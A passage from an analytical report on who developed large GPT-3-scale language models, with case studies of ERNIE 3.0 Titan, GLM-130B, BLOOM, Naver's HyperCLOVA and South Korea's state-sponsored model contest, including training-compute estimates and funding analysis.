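Forty billion still seems more likely. Ding and Xiao describe a specific early stop, and the developers wrote that the error was still falling when training ended and that their models were "still under-trained". If that figure is wrong, Cottier's list should include a fourteenth model, which also came from a large company with academic and state partners.

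### ERNIE 3.0 Titan: Baidu's model on a state laboratory's chips

Baidu contributed a model design, training text and software to its partnership, as well as computing. *ERNIE 3.0* (2021) describes a 10-billion-parameter model that Baidu trained on four terabytes of text and a knowledge graph, which is a database that stores facts as links between pairs of things. In *ERNIE 3.0 Titan*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021) scaled the same design up to 260 billion parameters and reused the text. They trained the model with Baidu's PaddlePaddle software and used Baidu's tools to label passages by topic, keyword and sentiment.

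ERNIE 3.0 Titan does not fit neatly into a definition based on GPT-3. It has a large shared network that feeds two small ones, one for understanding text and one for generating it. Baidu trained it to predict the next token, but also to fill in hidden words, put shuffled sentences back in order, match facts from the knowledge graph to sentences, and tell real paragraphs from ones generated by the earlier ERNIE.

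Peng Cheng Laboratory contributed a cluster of Ascend 910 chips and four of the 29 authors, one of whom shares first authorship with two Baidu researchers. Sun and colleagues report a configuration with 1,920 of the laboratory's chips, nearly as many as PanGu-α used. Using the cluster made the engineering harder, because Baidu had to train one model on two types of hardware with different software. The Ascend chips were slow to start small calculations, so the model's small upper networks delayed the rest of the computation. After Baidu's engineers redistributed the layers to account for this, throughput roughly doubled with 22% more chips.

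One possible reason Baidu used Chinese chips in addition to its own V100s is that it needed extra capacity. Ding and Xiao suggest another reason, that Chinese companies liked to advertise that they had trained their models on Chinese software and chips. Baidu's researchers stressed that they had used both Chinese software and Chinese chips.

The amount of compute used to train ERNIE 3.0 Titan is still unclear, and the best-known estimate seems to be a misreading. Ding and Xiao report that, by Baidu's estimate, training took 28 days on 2,048 V100s, which would be 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. But in Baidu's paper, Sun and colleagues give that calculation for GPT-3, to show how hard it is to train a model of that size, and they give no total for their own model. Ding and Xiao's table has a different figure for ERNIE 3.0 Titan, 4.2 × 10²² FLOP, which would put it below Cottier's threshold.

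ERNIE 3.0 Titan has 260 billion parameters, so it would cross the threshold after training on about 64 billion tokens. It may well have eventually passed that point, but Sun and colleagues wrote that it was "still in training" when they published, and that all their test results came from an insufficiently trained version. The case for including it is therefore the weakest among the Chinese entries on Cottier's list.

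### GLM-130B: five months in search of a sponsor

*GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) includes a short history of the project, which began with a brainstorming meeting of Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Group in December 2021. The group wanted to build a model in both Chinese and English that anyone could download. At first, the group could not find an organisation willing to sponsor such a large project and let the team give the model away.

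The Tsinghua team borrowed a small number of GPUs in January 2022 and began test runs. Their experience training models with about 10 billion parameters did not carry over well, and more than 30 preliminary trials at the larger scale failed. A second Tsinghua group, which specialises in parallel computing, helped to fix the bugs. In March the team was still short of computing power and was adapting its code to any machines that partners would let it try, including Huawei's Ascend chips and processors from two other Chinese makers, Hygon and Sunway.

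On 26 April Zhipu.AI agreed to sponsor the run. Training started on 6 May and ended on 3 July, on 96 servers with eight A100s each. The model processed 400 billion tokens, so training used 6 × (1.3 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹¹) = 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, almost exactly as much as GPT-3.

During months of failed trials, the team found a warning sign of training collapse that might have helped Meta's engineers when they trained OPT-175B. The first layer of a language model turns each token into a list of numbers. Early in training, the gradients in that layer (the signals for how to adjust its parameters) were often orders of magnitude larger than in the other layers, and they tended to jump a few steps before training collapsed. The team multiplied that layer's gradients by 0.1. The final run then became unstable only three times, all late in training, although hardware failures often interrupted it.

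The model was good by the standards of the time. It scored 44.8% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against GPT-3's 43.9%. On Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, it scored 11.7% against GPT-3's 14.6%. The comparison slightly favours it on some other tasks, because 5% of its training consisted of worked tasks with instructions, which GPT-3's training did not include. It beat ERNIE 3.0 Titan, which has twice as many parameters, on twelve Chinese tests, though the Titan scores came from the unfinished version.

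### A university model or a company model?

Fifteen of the paper's 18 authors list only Tsinghua as their affiliation, and the two students who led the project ran the training themselves. The training text also came from outside Zhipu. Most of the English half came from the Pile, and much of the Chinese half came from WuDaoCorpora, which the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) had released. China's national science foundation gave grants. Zhipu provided the GPUs and sent a team to help test the finished model and build a demonstration website.

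On that evidence, Tsinghua built GLM-130B and Zhipu paid for it, but the two were never really separate. Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Group in 2019. Jie Tang, the Tsinghua professor who led GLM-130B, was one of the people behind the company, and three of the Tsinghua authors, including both student leaders, did part of the work as interns there. Calling Zhipu an outside sponsor therefore overstates the university's self-sufficiency, but GLM-130B wasn't simply a company model either, since Tsinghua researchers designed and trained it.

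Each side's contribution is better judged by what it could have done alone. Tsinghua had the idea, the team and the code, but for nearly five months it could not get the chips. GLM-130B therefore shows that a university could supply nearly all of the skill needed to build a GPT-3-like model in 2022, but not that it could build one by itself. Cottier's phrase "a company working with academia" understates the university's role.

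It fits his finding in the strict sense only if Zhipu had more than $10 million, which Cottier inferred from the sponsorship itself. The paper's figures, 768 A100s running for 60 days, come to 1.1 million chip-hours. At the Google Cloud price Cottier used, $2.93 an hour, that would cost roughly $3.2 million, or about $2 million with a one-year discount. A startup with $8 million could have paid that if its investors accepted the risk.

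But Zeng, Liu and colleagues write of training on "its 96 A100" servers, apparently meaning Zhipu's. If Zhipu bought the servers, they would have cost about $19 million at NVIDIA's launch price of $199,000 each, which would settle the $10 million question. If it rented them, the sponsorship alone is weaker evidence than Cottier supposed. His guess was still sensible, but his 85% was most open to doubt for GLM-130B.

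### Ding and Xiao's 26 models

PanGu-α, ERNIE 3.0 Titan and GLM-130B may not be typical of large Chinese models. The political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Jenny Xiao studied a wider group of 26 from 2020 to 2022, chosen for their parameter counts and training compute. The group includes image and video models as well as language models, and they say it is not exhaustive. Ding and Xiao read the papers on these models, interviewed researchers at leading Chinese laboratories and followed discussions on Chinese social media.

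They do not calculate what share of the models came from joint projects, but their table names the developers. It lists more than one for 15 of the 26, or 58%. Sorting the same table by whether a company took part gives this:

| Developers listed | Models |
|---|---|
| A company alone | 7 |
| A company with universities or state-backed laboratories | 9 |
| No company | 10 |

None of the ten models built without a company is known to have come near Cottier's threshold, so none is a clear counterexample to his claim. Ding and Xiao give the chips and training time for five of them. The largest of those runs used 112 A100s for ten days. Even if every chip had worked at top speed throughout, that would be 3 × 10²² FLOP, less than a third of Cottier's threshold. Among the other five, the most plausible exception is Zidong Taichu, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which has 100 billion parameters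 and no published training time. However, it handles images and sound as well as text, so it isn't a plain language model.

The table's compute column has errors, so it is safer to work from the chips and running times. For ERNIE 3.0, Ding and Xiao list 10 billion parameters, 375 billion tokens and 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, but the 6ND rule gives 2.3 × 10²², nearly ten thousand times more. They list GLM-130B at 4.6 × 10²² FLOP and describe its hardware as 96 A100s, when it was 96 servers with eight A100s each. That mix-up probably explains the figure, since 96 chips working for 60 days at 30% of top speed would do 4.7 × 10²² operations. Taken at face value, the column shows only one Chinese model, Inspur's Yuan 1.0, above 10²³ FLOP.

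On the government, Ding and Xiao argue that it plays a much more prominent role in AI than Western governments do. It often brings companies and universities together directly and pays for computing. They contrast this with the older Chinese practice of handing out research grants, and they name three institutions that carry the new approach:

- BAAI, a nonprofit that the science ministry and the city of Beijing set up in 2018, which draws on scholars from Tsinghua and Peking University and on leaders from companies such as Baidu and ByteDance;
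- Zhejiang Lab, which the Zhejiang provincial government, Zhejiang University and Alibaba founded in 2017;
- Peng Cheng Laboratory, which dates from March 2018 and works with universities in mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau and Singapore.

At least one of these helped develop 11 of the 26 models, and BAAI helped develop nine of them. That supports the claim that the state was heavily involved. The comparison with the West has less support, because Ding and Xiao did not survey Western projects in the same way.

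The state-backed laboratories also had less to do with the largest language models than those numbers suggest. BAAI's most famous release, WuDao 2.0, drew headlines in 2021 as a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. Ding and Xiao point out that WuDao 2.0 was a family of separate models and that no paper clearly describes the largest one. Zeng, Liu and colleagues, who had worked on it, say it was a sparse model with 480 component networks, only some of which process each token. BAAI's role in GLM-130B is uncertain because Ding and Xiao list BAAI as a developer, but the model's paper credits only Tsinghua and Zhipu.

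Among the dense language models near GPT-3's scale, the state's clearest contribution was the computing power that Peng Cheng Laboratory provided for ERNIE 3.0 Titan. Inspur had no known partner. This fits Cottier's impression that governments preferred to support organisations that already had the necessary staff, though three or four projects are weak evidence for a general rule about Chinese policy.

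### Z.ai, state firms and company-only models since 2023

The doubt about Zhipu's capital no longer applies. The company took the name Z.ai in 2025, and in March of that year alone, state-backed investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu committed about 1.8 billion yuan (roughly $250 million) to it. It listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. It is still connected to Tsinghua, whose name appears next to the company's on the 2025 paper about GLM-4.5, but the company now develops and sells the models, and publishes the weights of many of them.

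Other leading Chinese developers build their models without a university partner. Alibaba worked with Tsinghua on several of the projects in Ding and Xiao's table, but it builds its Qwen models in-house. Alibaba says it trained Qwen2.5-72B, a dense model from 2024, on 18 trillion tokens, which works out to 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 25 times GPT-3's total. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, also trains its main models alone. They are sparse, so they would fall outside Cottier's definition regardless of how much computing they used.

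The state's role has changed more than it has shrunk. Local governments now buy stakes in companies like Z.ai, and some state-backed laboratories build on company models, as Shanghai AI Laboratory did in 2025 when it built Intern-S1 on Alibaba's Qwen3. State-owned firms also train models. China Telecom reports training a dense model with 115 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, about 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, using Chinese chips. Under Cottier's categories, China Telecom is a well-funded company with a machine learning team, so a model that the Chinese state owns outright would count towards the part of his finding that seems to be about private companies.

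## BLOOM: Hugging Face, French public computing and a volunteer research workshop

BLOOM is a 176-billion-parameter model released in July 2022. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers, led the training, using chips supplied by the French state. This reversed the arrangement for GLM-130B, in which a company supplied chips to a university team. Hundreds of volunteers also worked on BLOOM through BigScience, a research workshop that lasted about a year and a half.

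### How the workshop ran

BigScience began with conversations in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and two French officials, Stéphane Requena of GENCI and Pierre-François Lavallée of IDRIS. GENCI, the state agency that provides supercomputers to French researchers, owns the Jean Zay supercomputer, and IDRIS, a national computing centre, operates it. According to *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), the three men discussed what Jean Zay, with its nearly 2,700 GPUs, could do for AI research, and soon settled on a language model with around 100 billion parameters. Companies were training most such models in private, with no oversight from other researchers.

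Once GENCI had granted the computing time, Hugging Face and French researchers in natural language processing started the project and opened it to others. More than 1,200 people registered. Akiki and colleagues could trace direct contributions to the released work from 365 of them, in 38 countries.

BigScience was an informal collaboration with no legal entity of its own. The organisers considered setting one up but decided it would take too long. Staying informal made it easy for people in industry to join, because their managers did not need to approve a formal partnership. But BigScience could not pay its contributors or buy licences for text, and companies with cautious legal departments found it harder to take part.

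The project began with ten working groups and grew to 30. Each group had chairs and covered one part of the project, such as the training text, the engineering or the law. The groups decided by consensus. Before going ahead with a decision, they dealt with the concerns of everyone who was affected by it or knew the subject. The chairs held a call every two weeks, and most other discussion took place in writing on Hugging Face's Slack.

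Consensus takes time, and BigScience could use the computer only for a fixed period. Akiki and colleagues write that when a deadline approached, Hugging Face often stepped in with its own resources, and that the project might well have achieved less without them. Three of the paper's seven authors worked at Hugging Face, so they had some reason to stress its role, but they were also presenting BigScience as a model of bottom-up research, which made this awkward to admit. They surveyed participants at the end, and most of the suggestions were for more steering, more funding and a chance to join earlier, though only 24 people replied.

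### Text in 46 languages

The volunteers had more influence on the training text than on any other part of the model. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) describes this text, a 1.6-terabyte collection called ROOTS that covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. BigScience started with eight of the world's most spoken languages. Three or more participants fluent in another language could add it if they agreed to choose its sources and guide how the engineers processed it. Participants found 252 sources, many of them at events that BigScience ran with groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages. Fluent speakers also set the filters that removed spam and garbled text in each language.

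Hand-picked sources did not provide enough text for a model of this size, so 38% of ROOTS came from OSCAR, an existing collection of web pages. The amount of text also varies greatly by language. English makes up 30% of the collection, simplified Chinese 16% and French 13%. The African languages of the Niger-Congo family, about 20 of the 46, together make up 0.4 of the roughly 1,600 gigabytes.

### The training run on Jean Zay

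BigScience's engineers first tried a model with 104 billion parameters on V100 chips, and training collapsed beyond recovery. They suspected the number format, float16, which covers such a narrow range that large values overflow. The A100s they later got on Jean Zay also support bfloat16, a less precise format with a much wider range, and the problem went away when they switched to it.

As a precaution, the engineers had also added a step that rescales the output of the model's first layer, where Tsinghua's team found its warning sign of collapse. They kept the step even though it made models in smaller tests worse at tasks without worked examples. Le Scao and colleagues suggest that bfloat16 may have made it unnecessary.

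The final run used 384 A100s, with four spare servers of eight chips each. It took 1,082,990 chip-hours, or about 117 days on 384 chips, slightly longer than the "about 3.5 months" in the paper. BLOOM has 176.2 billion parameters and processed 366 billion tokens, so by the 6ND rule:

C ≈ 6 × (1.762 × 10¹¹) × (3.66 × 10¹¹) = 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP

That is about a quarter more than GPT-3, and well above Cottier's threshold.

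ROOTS contains about 341 billion tokens, and the BLOOM team planned to train on them once. DeepMind published its revised scaling law while BLOOM was training, so the team added 25 billion tokens of repeated text. BLOOM was still trained on only about two tokens per parameter, compared with 78 for Cottier's cheapest equivalent of GPT-3.

The run went much more smoothly than Meta's. One or two chips failed each week, but the system automatically switched to a spare server. It lost little work because it saved a copy of the model every three hours. The prediction error jumped only once and soon came back down. A software bug and a shortage of disk space caused the longest stoppages, which lasted five to ten hours. BigScience also had fewer than half as many chips as Meta, so fewer could fail.

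Le Scao and colleagues report 156 trillion operations a second per chip in their fastest configuration, half of an A100's top speed. Dividing the 6ND total by the chip-hours gives an average of 99 trillion, or 32% of top speed. Much of the gap probably comes from a memory-saving method in which chips discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. Engineers often count this extra work, which the 6ND total excludes. BigScience's 32% utilisation is close to the 30% that Cottier assumed for a less experienced team on rented chips.

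### Who did the engineering

Cottier thought Stas Bekman, an engineer at Hugging Face, was the lead contributor to BLOOM's development. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* credits Wolf with the idea for the project and six groups with the engineering, starting with the company's BigScience team.

Much of the code came from larger companies. BigScience used Megatron-DeepSpeed, which combines NVIDIA's Megatron-LM with Microsoft's DeepSpeed. Megatron-LM supplied the code for the network, and both tools helped split the training across chips. NVIDIA and Microsoft had already used the combination to train Megatron-Turing NLG, another of Cottier's thirteen models.

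Staff from both companies also helped directly. Le Scao and colleagues name 28 people who worked on the code and infrastructure for training BLOOM. They include Mohammad Shoeybi and Jared Casper, who developed Megatron-LM at NVIDIA, and Jeff Rasley, Samyam Rajbhandari and Olatunji Ruwase from Microsoft's DeepSpeed team. The paper doesn't list what each person did, but Ruwase is also one of its 35 "major contributors", people who gave BigScience more than a fifth of their time or without whom BLOOM would not have existed. The 28 also include Requena, Lavallée and other staff from the French computing centre.

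### A public model or a company model?

| Contributor | What it gave |
|---|---|
| French state (GENCI and IDRIS) | computing time worth about $3.4 million; staff to run the computer |
| Hugging Face | the lead engineer; two project managers, one of them part-time; storage; some computing for development and smaller models |
| NVIDIA and Microsoft | training software; engineers' time |
| Volunteers and their employers | text sources, filters, tests, legal and ethical work |
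| CoreWeave (a cloud company) and EleutherAI | computing for many of the tests |

Cottier's estimate of $3.4 million is close to what the final run would have cost on rented chips. At Google Cloud's price of $2.93 an hour, 1,082,990 chip-hours come to $3.2 million. The cost to the state was probably lower, since it owned the machine. If owned chips cost 30% of the rental price, as Cottier assumed, the final run cost about $1 million.

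But BigScience used Jean Zay for more than the final run. Le Scao and colleagues estimate that the final run caused 37% of the carbon emissions from the workshop's computing there. If computing time followed the same ratio, the whole project used 2.7 times as much as the final run, close to the factor of three Cottier assumed for a typical project. Renting that much computing time would have cost about $8.6 million, so $3.4 million may understate what the state gave.

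The main reason to call BLOOM a public model is the source of that computing. Tsinghua's team had spent nearly five months looking for chips, while BigScience got the use of them from a public body, on a publicly owned machine. The project started only after GENCI awarded the grant. Many of the participants worked at French universities and public research institutes, and the purpose was to give the model away. On BLOOM's model card, the document that describes the model to its users, BigScience lists the French government first among the funders, ahead of Hugging Face and the contributors' own organisations.

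Hugging Face thought of the project, managed it, led the training and stepped in when the volunteers could not agree in time. The French state supplied a computer and people who knew how to run it, much as Peng Cheng Laboratory did for Baidu, but it did not choose the model's design or training text.

It is also unclear how much BLOOM's completion depended on the volunteers. Akiki and colleagues acknowledge that far fewer people could have trained a multilingual model, using a few of the technical groups and an existing web collection such as OSCAR. The volunteers had more influence on what kind of model BLOOM was, especially its languages and documentation, than on whether it was built.

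Hugging Face had raised at least $40 million, so it could have paid the $3.4 million itself with about a twelfth of that sum. AI21 Labs probably spent a larger share of its funding on Jurassic-1-Jumbo, but it could sell access to its model. A startup would find it harder to justify spending that much on a model it meant to give away. It is even harder to see who would have led the training without Hugging Face. French public institutions had good language researchers, but there is no sign that they were planning a run of this size alone.

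Cottier listed BLOOM as a joint project and thought that most of the money and labour came from the government agencies and Hugging Face. That seems right, though it has to be simplified in a database with only one label per model. BLOOM is good evidence that a state could sponsor a GPT-3-like model in 2022, but much weaker evidence that a state or a group of volunteers could build one without a company.

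### Weights for anyone, with 13 restrictions

BigScience let anyone download BLOOM's weights free of charge, whereas Meta and Tsinghua asked people to apply for theirs. It also published five smaller versions, the smallest with 560 million parameters. BigScience could redistribute only 223 of the 498 datasets in ROOTS, the model's training text, because of licences, privacy risks and agreements with the original owners.

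The weights came with a new Responsible AI License (RAIL) that contains 13 restrictions on use. For example, users may not use the model to give medical advice or to predict whether a particular person will commit a crime. The restrictions also cover models made by training BLOOM further or by training another model on its outputs. The source code has a separate licence, Apache 2.0, without such restrictions.

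Le Scao and colleagues present the licence as a balance between open access and responsible use. It gives a cautious company or hospital a reason to avoid the forbidden uses. It can do little to stop someone who downloads the weights and ignores the terms, because they run the model on their own machines, where nobody else can see its output. Enforcing the restrictions would mean going to court, and BigScience was not a legal entity.

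### Results against GPT-3 and OPT-175B

In English, BLOOM was about as good as the original GPT-3. The clearest evidence comes from HELM, a set of tests from Stanford University that gave each model five worked examples per task. BLOOM was roughly as accurate as the 2020 version of GPT-3, less accurate than OPT-175B, and much less accurate than the improved GPT-3 that OpenAI was selling by then. OPT therefore seems to have done slightly better on HELM than the original GPT-3, which is hard to reconcile with Cottier's later view that OPT was significantly less capable.

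BLOOM did better against OPT in tests run by BLOOM's own developers. They used seven English tasks from SuperGLUE, a language-understanding benchmark, and wrote the prompts without tuning them to any model. Without worked examples, BLOOM was generally behind OPT. With one example, it was ahead on four tasks and level on the other three. These results aren't strong evidence that the models were equal, because average scores on most of the tasks were close to guessing. Of the four tasks where BLOOM was ahead, both models clearly beat guessing on only one, which has just 56 questions.

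A result near GPT-3's is still respectable, given that BLOOM was trained on much less English. If English made up the same share of BLOOM's training tokens as of its training text, about 110 billion of its 366 billion tokens were English, compared with most of GPT-3's 300 billion.

In return, BigScience gained better performance in some other languages. BLOOM summarised articles better than OPT across a set of nine languages, but OPT was at a disadvantage because its training text was mainly English. Translation is a more useful test. On a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a human translation, BLOOM scored 37.4 from Swahili into English, compared with 30.4 for M2M, a much smaller model that Meta built specially for translation. Both models scored 1.3 from Swahili into Yoruba, which is too low to be useful. BLOOM therefore did not necessarily work well in all 46 of its listed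 languages.

BLOOM was weak at programming for its size. On HumanEval, a test of short coding problems, it solved 15.5% at the first attempt. EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, with about a ninth as many parameters, solved 15.4%. A 12-billion-parameter version of Codex, which OpenAI had trained further on code, solved 28.8%.

### BLOOMZ, BigCode and later French models

BigScience trained BLOOM further on written instructions, using 83 datasets for tasks such as translation and question answering. The resulting model, BLOOMZ, was significantly better than BLOOM at following requests that included no examples. But other models soon overtook both. In February 2023 Meta introduced LLaMA and reported that its 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. BLOOM's weights take up about 350 gigabytes, so few people had a reason to keep running it once a much smaller model did better. Hugging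 Face still hosts the weights.

The workshop ended in May 2022, but its way of working continued in BigCode, which Akiki and colleagues name as a follow-up. Hugging Face ran BigCode with ServiceNow, an American software company, as an open collaboration to build models that write code rather than general text. Its StarCoder model of 2023 has 15.5 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens, which took 9.3 × 10²² FLOP, just under Cottier's threshold. The largest StarCoder2 model, from 2024, has 15 billion parameters and trained on more than 4 trillion tokens. That took at least 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is above the threshold and nearly as much as BLOOM. NVIDIA, a chipmaker, trained this model on its own machines, whereas the French state had provided the computing for BLOOM.

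The French software company Linagora and an open community called OpenLLM-France also used Jean Zay to train a model above the threshold, Lucie-7B. They released it in January 2025 after training it on about 3 trillion tokens, which took 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. As with BLOOM, a company led the work on a public machine, but Lucie-7B took less than a third of BLOOM's compute. The largest company models were by then using far more. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a hundred times as much as BLOOM, and no open workshop is publicly known to have trained a model with close to that much compute.

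## South Korea: from Naver's HyperCLOVA to state-sponsored company consortia

Naver, South Korea's largest internet company, announced HyperCLOVA in May 2021. It had its own supercomputer, whereas BLOOM's builders depended on one owned by the French state. There is no sign that Naver took public money for the model. Four years later, the South Korean government became a sponsor, offering chips and data to five groups of companies, universities and research institutes, each led by a company. The government has been eliminating groups in rounds and dropped Naver's in the first.

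### HyperCLOVA's missing token count

Naver's supercomputer, an NVIDIA system, began operating in October 2020, five months after GPT-3's publication. When Naver announced HyperCLOVA, it said the model had 204 billion parameters and that 97% of the training text was Korean. It promised South Korea "AI sovereignty" at a time when most alternatives worked in English or Chinese. The company mentioned its joint research centres with Seoul National University and KAIST, a science and technology university, only as a sign of its research strength.

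*What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (Kim, Kim et al., 2021) describes eight smaller versions of HyperCLOVA, the largest with 82 billion parameters. None of its authors lists a university affiliation. They collected 562 billion tokens, partly from Naver's own services. Nearly half came from blogs, and much of the rest from online communities, news and a Korean question-and-answer site. Less than 0.02% of GPT-3's training text was Korean, so few organisations outside Naver could have trained a comparable Korean model at the time, even if they had the chips.

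Kim and colleagues also changed how the model splits text into tokens. GPT-3's method breaks a Korean character into three bytes, whereas theirs first cuts sentences into morphemes, the smallest units of meaning, which separates nouns from the particles attached to them. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of exactly correct answers on a Korean reading test from 51.3% to 55.3%, but made translation from Korean into English slightly worse.

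Naver has never clearly stated how many tokens it trained the 204-billion-parameter model on, so estimates of the training compute differ more than tenfold. The Akronomicon's low estimate would correspond to about 44 billion tokens. The high estimate, 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP, assumes that the model trained on all 560 billion tokens in Naver's announcement, as does Cottier's cross-check from the 82-billion-parameter version.

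That assumption is probably wrong. In the paper, 560 billion is the size of the collection, and Kim and colleagues drew random samples from it for training. Their 82-billion-parameter model trained on 150 billion tokens for the main experiments and on 300 billion for the version that Naver's product teams used. If the largest model also trained on 300 billion, then:

C ≈ 6 × (2.04 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP

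That is slightly more than GPT-3. It is still a guess, but the model would have crossed Cottier's threshold after only 82 billion tokens.

Naver's 82-billion-parameter model took 13.4 days to train on its first 150 billion tokens, using 1,024 A100s. At the same speed, the largest model would need about 67 days for 300 billion tokens and 124 days for 560 billion. Naver had the machine for about seven months before the announcement, so even the longer run was possible, though it would have left less time for the other models.

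The 82-billion-parameter model alone qualifies Naver as a builder. Training it on 300 billion tokens took 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Naver's place on Cottier's list is therefore fairly secure, although he had not had time to examine the paper.

The paper also allows a rough estimate of the cost. Naver got about 62 trillion operations a second from each chip, or 20% of an A100's top speed. That is about the same share as OpenAI got from its V100s and less than half of what Meta reported. At that speed, 67 days on 1,024 chips would cost $4.8 million at the Google Cloud price Cottier used, compared with Naver's total assets of about $13 billion.

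### Five teams, with chips and data from the state

The Ministry of Science and ICT launched its Independent AI Foundation Model Project in June 2025 to develop Korean models that reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading ones. Fifteen groups applied, according to Inven Global's *Naver Cloud, UpStage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research*, and ten presented their plans before the ministry picked five that August. A sixth, led by the startup Motif Technologies, joined in early 2026.

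| Lead company | What it is | Chips from the state at entry | Result by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naver Cloud | Naver's cloud business | none; leased its own to the project | out, January 2026 |
| NC AI | AI company from the games maker NCSoft | 512 B200s or 1,024 H100s | out, January 2026 |
| SK Telecom | mobile operator | none; leased its own to the project | in the last three |
| LG AI Research | LG Group's AI laboratory | 512 B200s or 1,024 H100s | in the last three |
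| Upstage | startup | 512 B200s or 1,024 H100s | in the last three |
| Motif Technologies | startup | 768 B200s | out, August 2026 |

The chip figures for 2025 come from Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*. Digital Today's *Additional call for Dokpamoh project receives applications* reports that the ministry later offered 768 B200s to a single newcomer, so the 2025 figures seem to be per team. NVIDIA's H100 followed the A100, and the B200 is newer still. At 30% of their top speed, 1,024 H100s do 10²³ operations in about four days, so a team could have passed Cottier's threshold in its first week if it had been ready to train.

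The ministry also provided shared training data worth 10 billion won (about $7 million) and gave each team 2.8 billion won to build its own datasets. It provided broadcast video worth 20 billion won as well, according to the Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025). To attract researchers from abroad, the ministry offered to match salaries of up to 2 billion won a year. Only Upstage asked for help with hiring, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government Budget Invested in GPUs, Data, and Labor Costs*.

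In return, the teams had to train their models from scratch, and the ministry planned to drop one team every six months. The companies had proposed open-source terms that would let other firms use the models commercially.

Universities took part as members of these groups. Seoul National University and KAIST, for example, joined SK Telecom's. ETRI, the country's leading government-funded research institute, joined NC AI's group rather than leading its own, and worked on a model of about 100 billion parameters.

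### Naver and the from-scratch rule

The ministry announced the first results in January 2026. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, a panel of experts for 35 and users for 25, and LG came first in all three categories. Naver was eliminated over the originality of its model rather than its score.

Accounts differ on what Naver had done. The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project* says the ministry's reason was that Naver had fine-tuned existing overseas models, meaning it had trained them further. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project*, which includes a transcript of the ministry's briefing, gives the narrower reason that Naver had borrowed the weights of an encoder. An encoder converts images or sound into numbers that the language model can process. A company can borrow one and still train the language model itself.

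The narrower account is more credible because it includes the ministry's own answers to questions. The decision made sense for a project about independence, since using a borrowed part means relying on its maker. But it is weak evidence about Naver's ability to train a language model, and a foreign encoder would not disqualify a company under Cottier's definition. Of the five companies the ministry chose, only Naver was on Cottier's 2022 list.

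The ministry had planned to keep four teams but had only three left, so it opened an extra place. Naver and NC AI declined to try again, as did the internet company Kakao, which had not been selected as one of the original five teams. An official at an AI startup told Korea JoongAng Daily that forming and running a large consortium was a heavy burden for a small firm (*Korea's homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms*, 2026). Only Motif and another startup, Trillion Labs, applied.

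### The models, and why Motif lost

The models grew quickly. SK Telecom entered A.X K1, with 519 billion parameters, in the first round and A.X K2, with 688 billion, in the second. LG's K-EXAONE had 236 billion parameters, and K-EXAONE 2.0 had 750 billion. Upstage began with a model of about 100 billion parameters and planned to reach 200 billion and then 300 billion.

These sizes are not comparable with GPT-3's, because the first-round models from SK Telecom, LG and Upstage are all sparse. SK Telecom reports that A.X K1 uses 33 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Applying the 6ND rule to those 33 billion parameters gives 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, about six times GPT-3's. A.X K1 still falls outside Cottier's definition because it is sparse.

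SK Telecom said its group would release A.X K1 as open source and disclose part of the training data, according to AAP's *SK Telecom Unveils A.X K1, Korea's First 500B-Scale Hyperscale AI Model*. LG has published the weights of K-EXAONE 2.0.

The second evaluation, in August 2026, eliminated the team with the best result on the best-known test, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The index combines many tests into one score out of 100. The index scores below come from *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026), and the totals for SK Telecom and Upstage come from Newspim's *LG AI's K-EXAONE 2.0 has caught up with China's DeepSeek* (2026).

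| Team | Model | Index score | Ministry's total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 37 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | third place |
| Motif Technologies | Motif 3 | 47 | 65.8 |

The ministry's scoring explains most of the reversal. Han (2026), in *Second Round of Dokpamo*, reports that the ministry converted the index to a 25-point scale, on which Motif's 47 became 11.75 points. LG's 31 would become 7.75, so Motif's 16-point lead on the index was worth four points in the contest. Motif received 27.1 points from experts and 14.1 from users, and it evidently lost more in those categories than it gained on the index. LG had the lowest benchmark score of the four teams but came first with both experts and users.

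Motif filed an objection and asked for the detailed scores and criteria. The ministry defended its weighting and promised a decision within 15 days. It had already released some scores after critics complained of a "blind evaluation", according to Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026). The contest still had the same three teams in October.

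The weighting is defensible because the ministry wants Korean companies and public bodies to use these models, and users may notice faults that benchmarks miss. But the ministry defined success as reaching 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, and it removed the team that was closest to them, at least on the index.

LG has since worked on its weak point. In November 2026 it made K-EXAONE 2.5, a further-trained version, free for anyone to use through an API. LG reports that its score on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can do office tasks with business software, rose from 16.9 to 74.6 in eight weeks, level with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Newspim points out that LG ran the tests itself and chose one of DeepSeek's lighter models for the comparison. K-EXAONE 2.5 supports only Korean and English, while version 2.0 supported ten languages, and LG published no scores on Korean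 benchmarks.

### Did public money create new builders?

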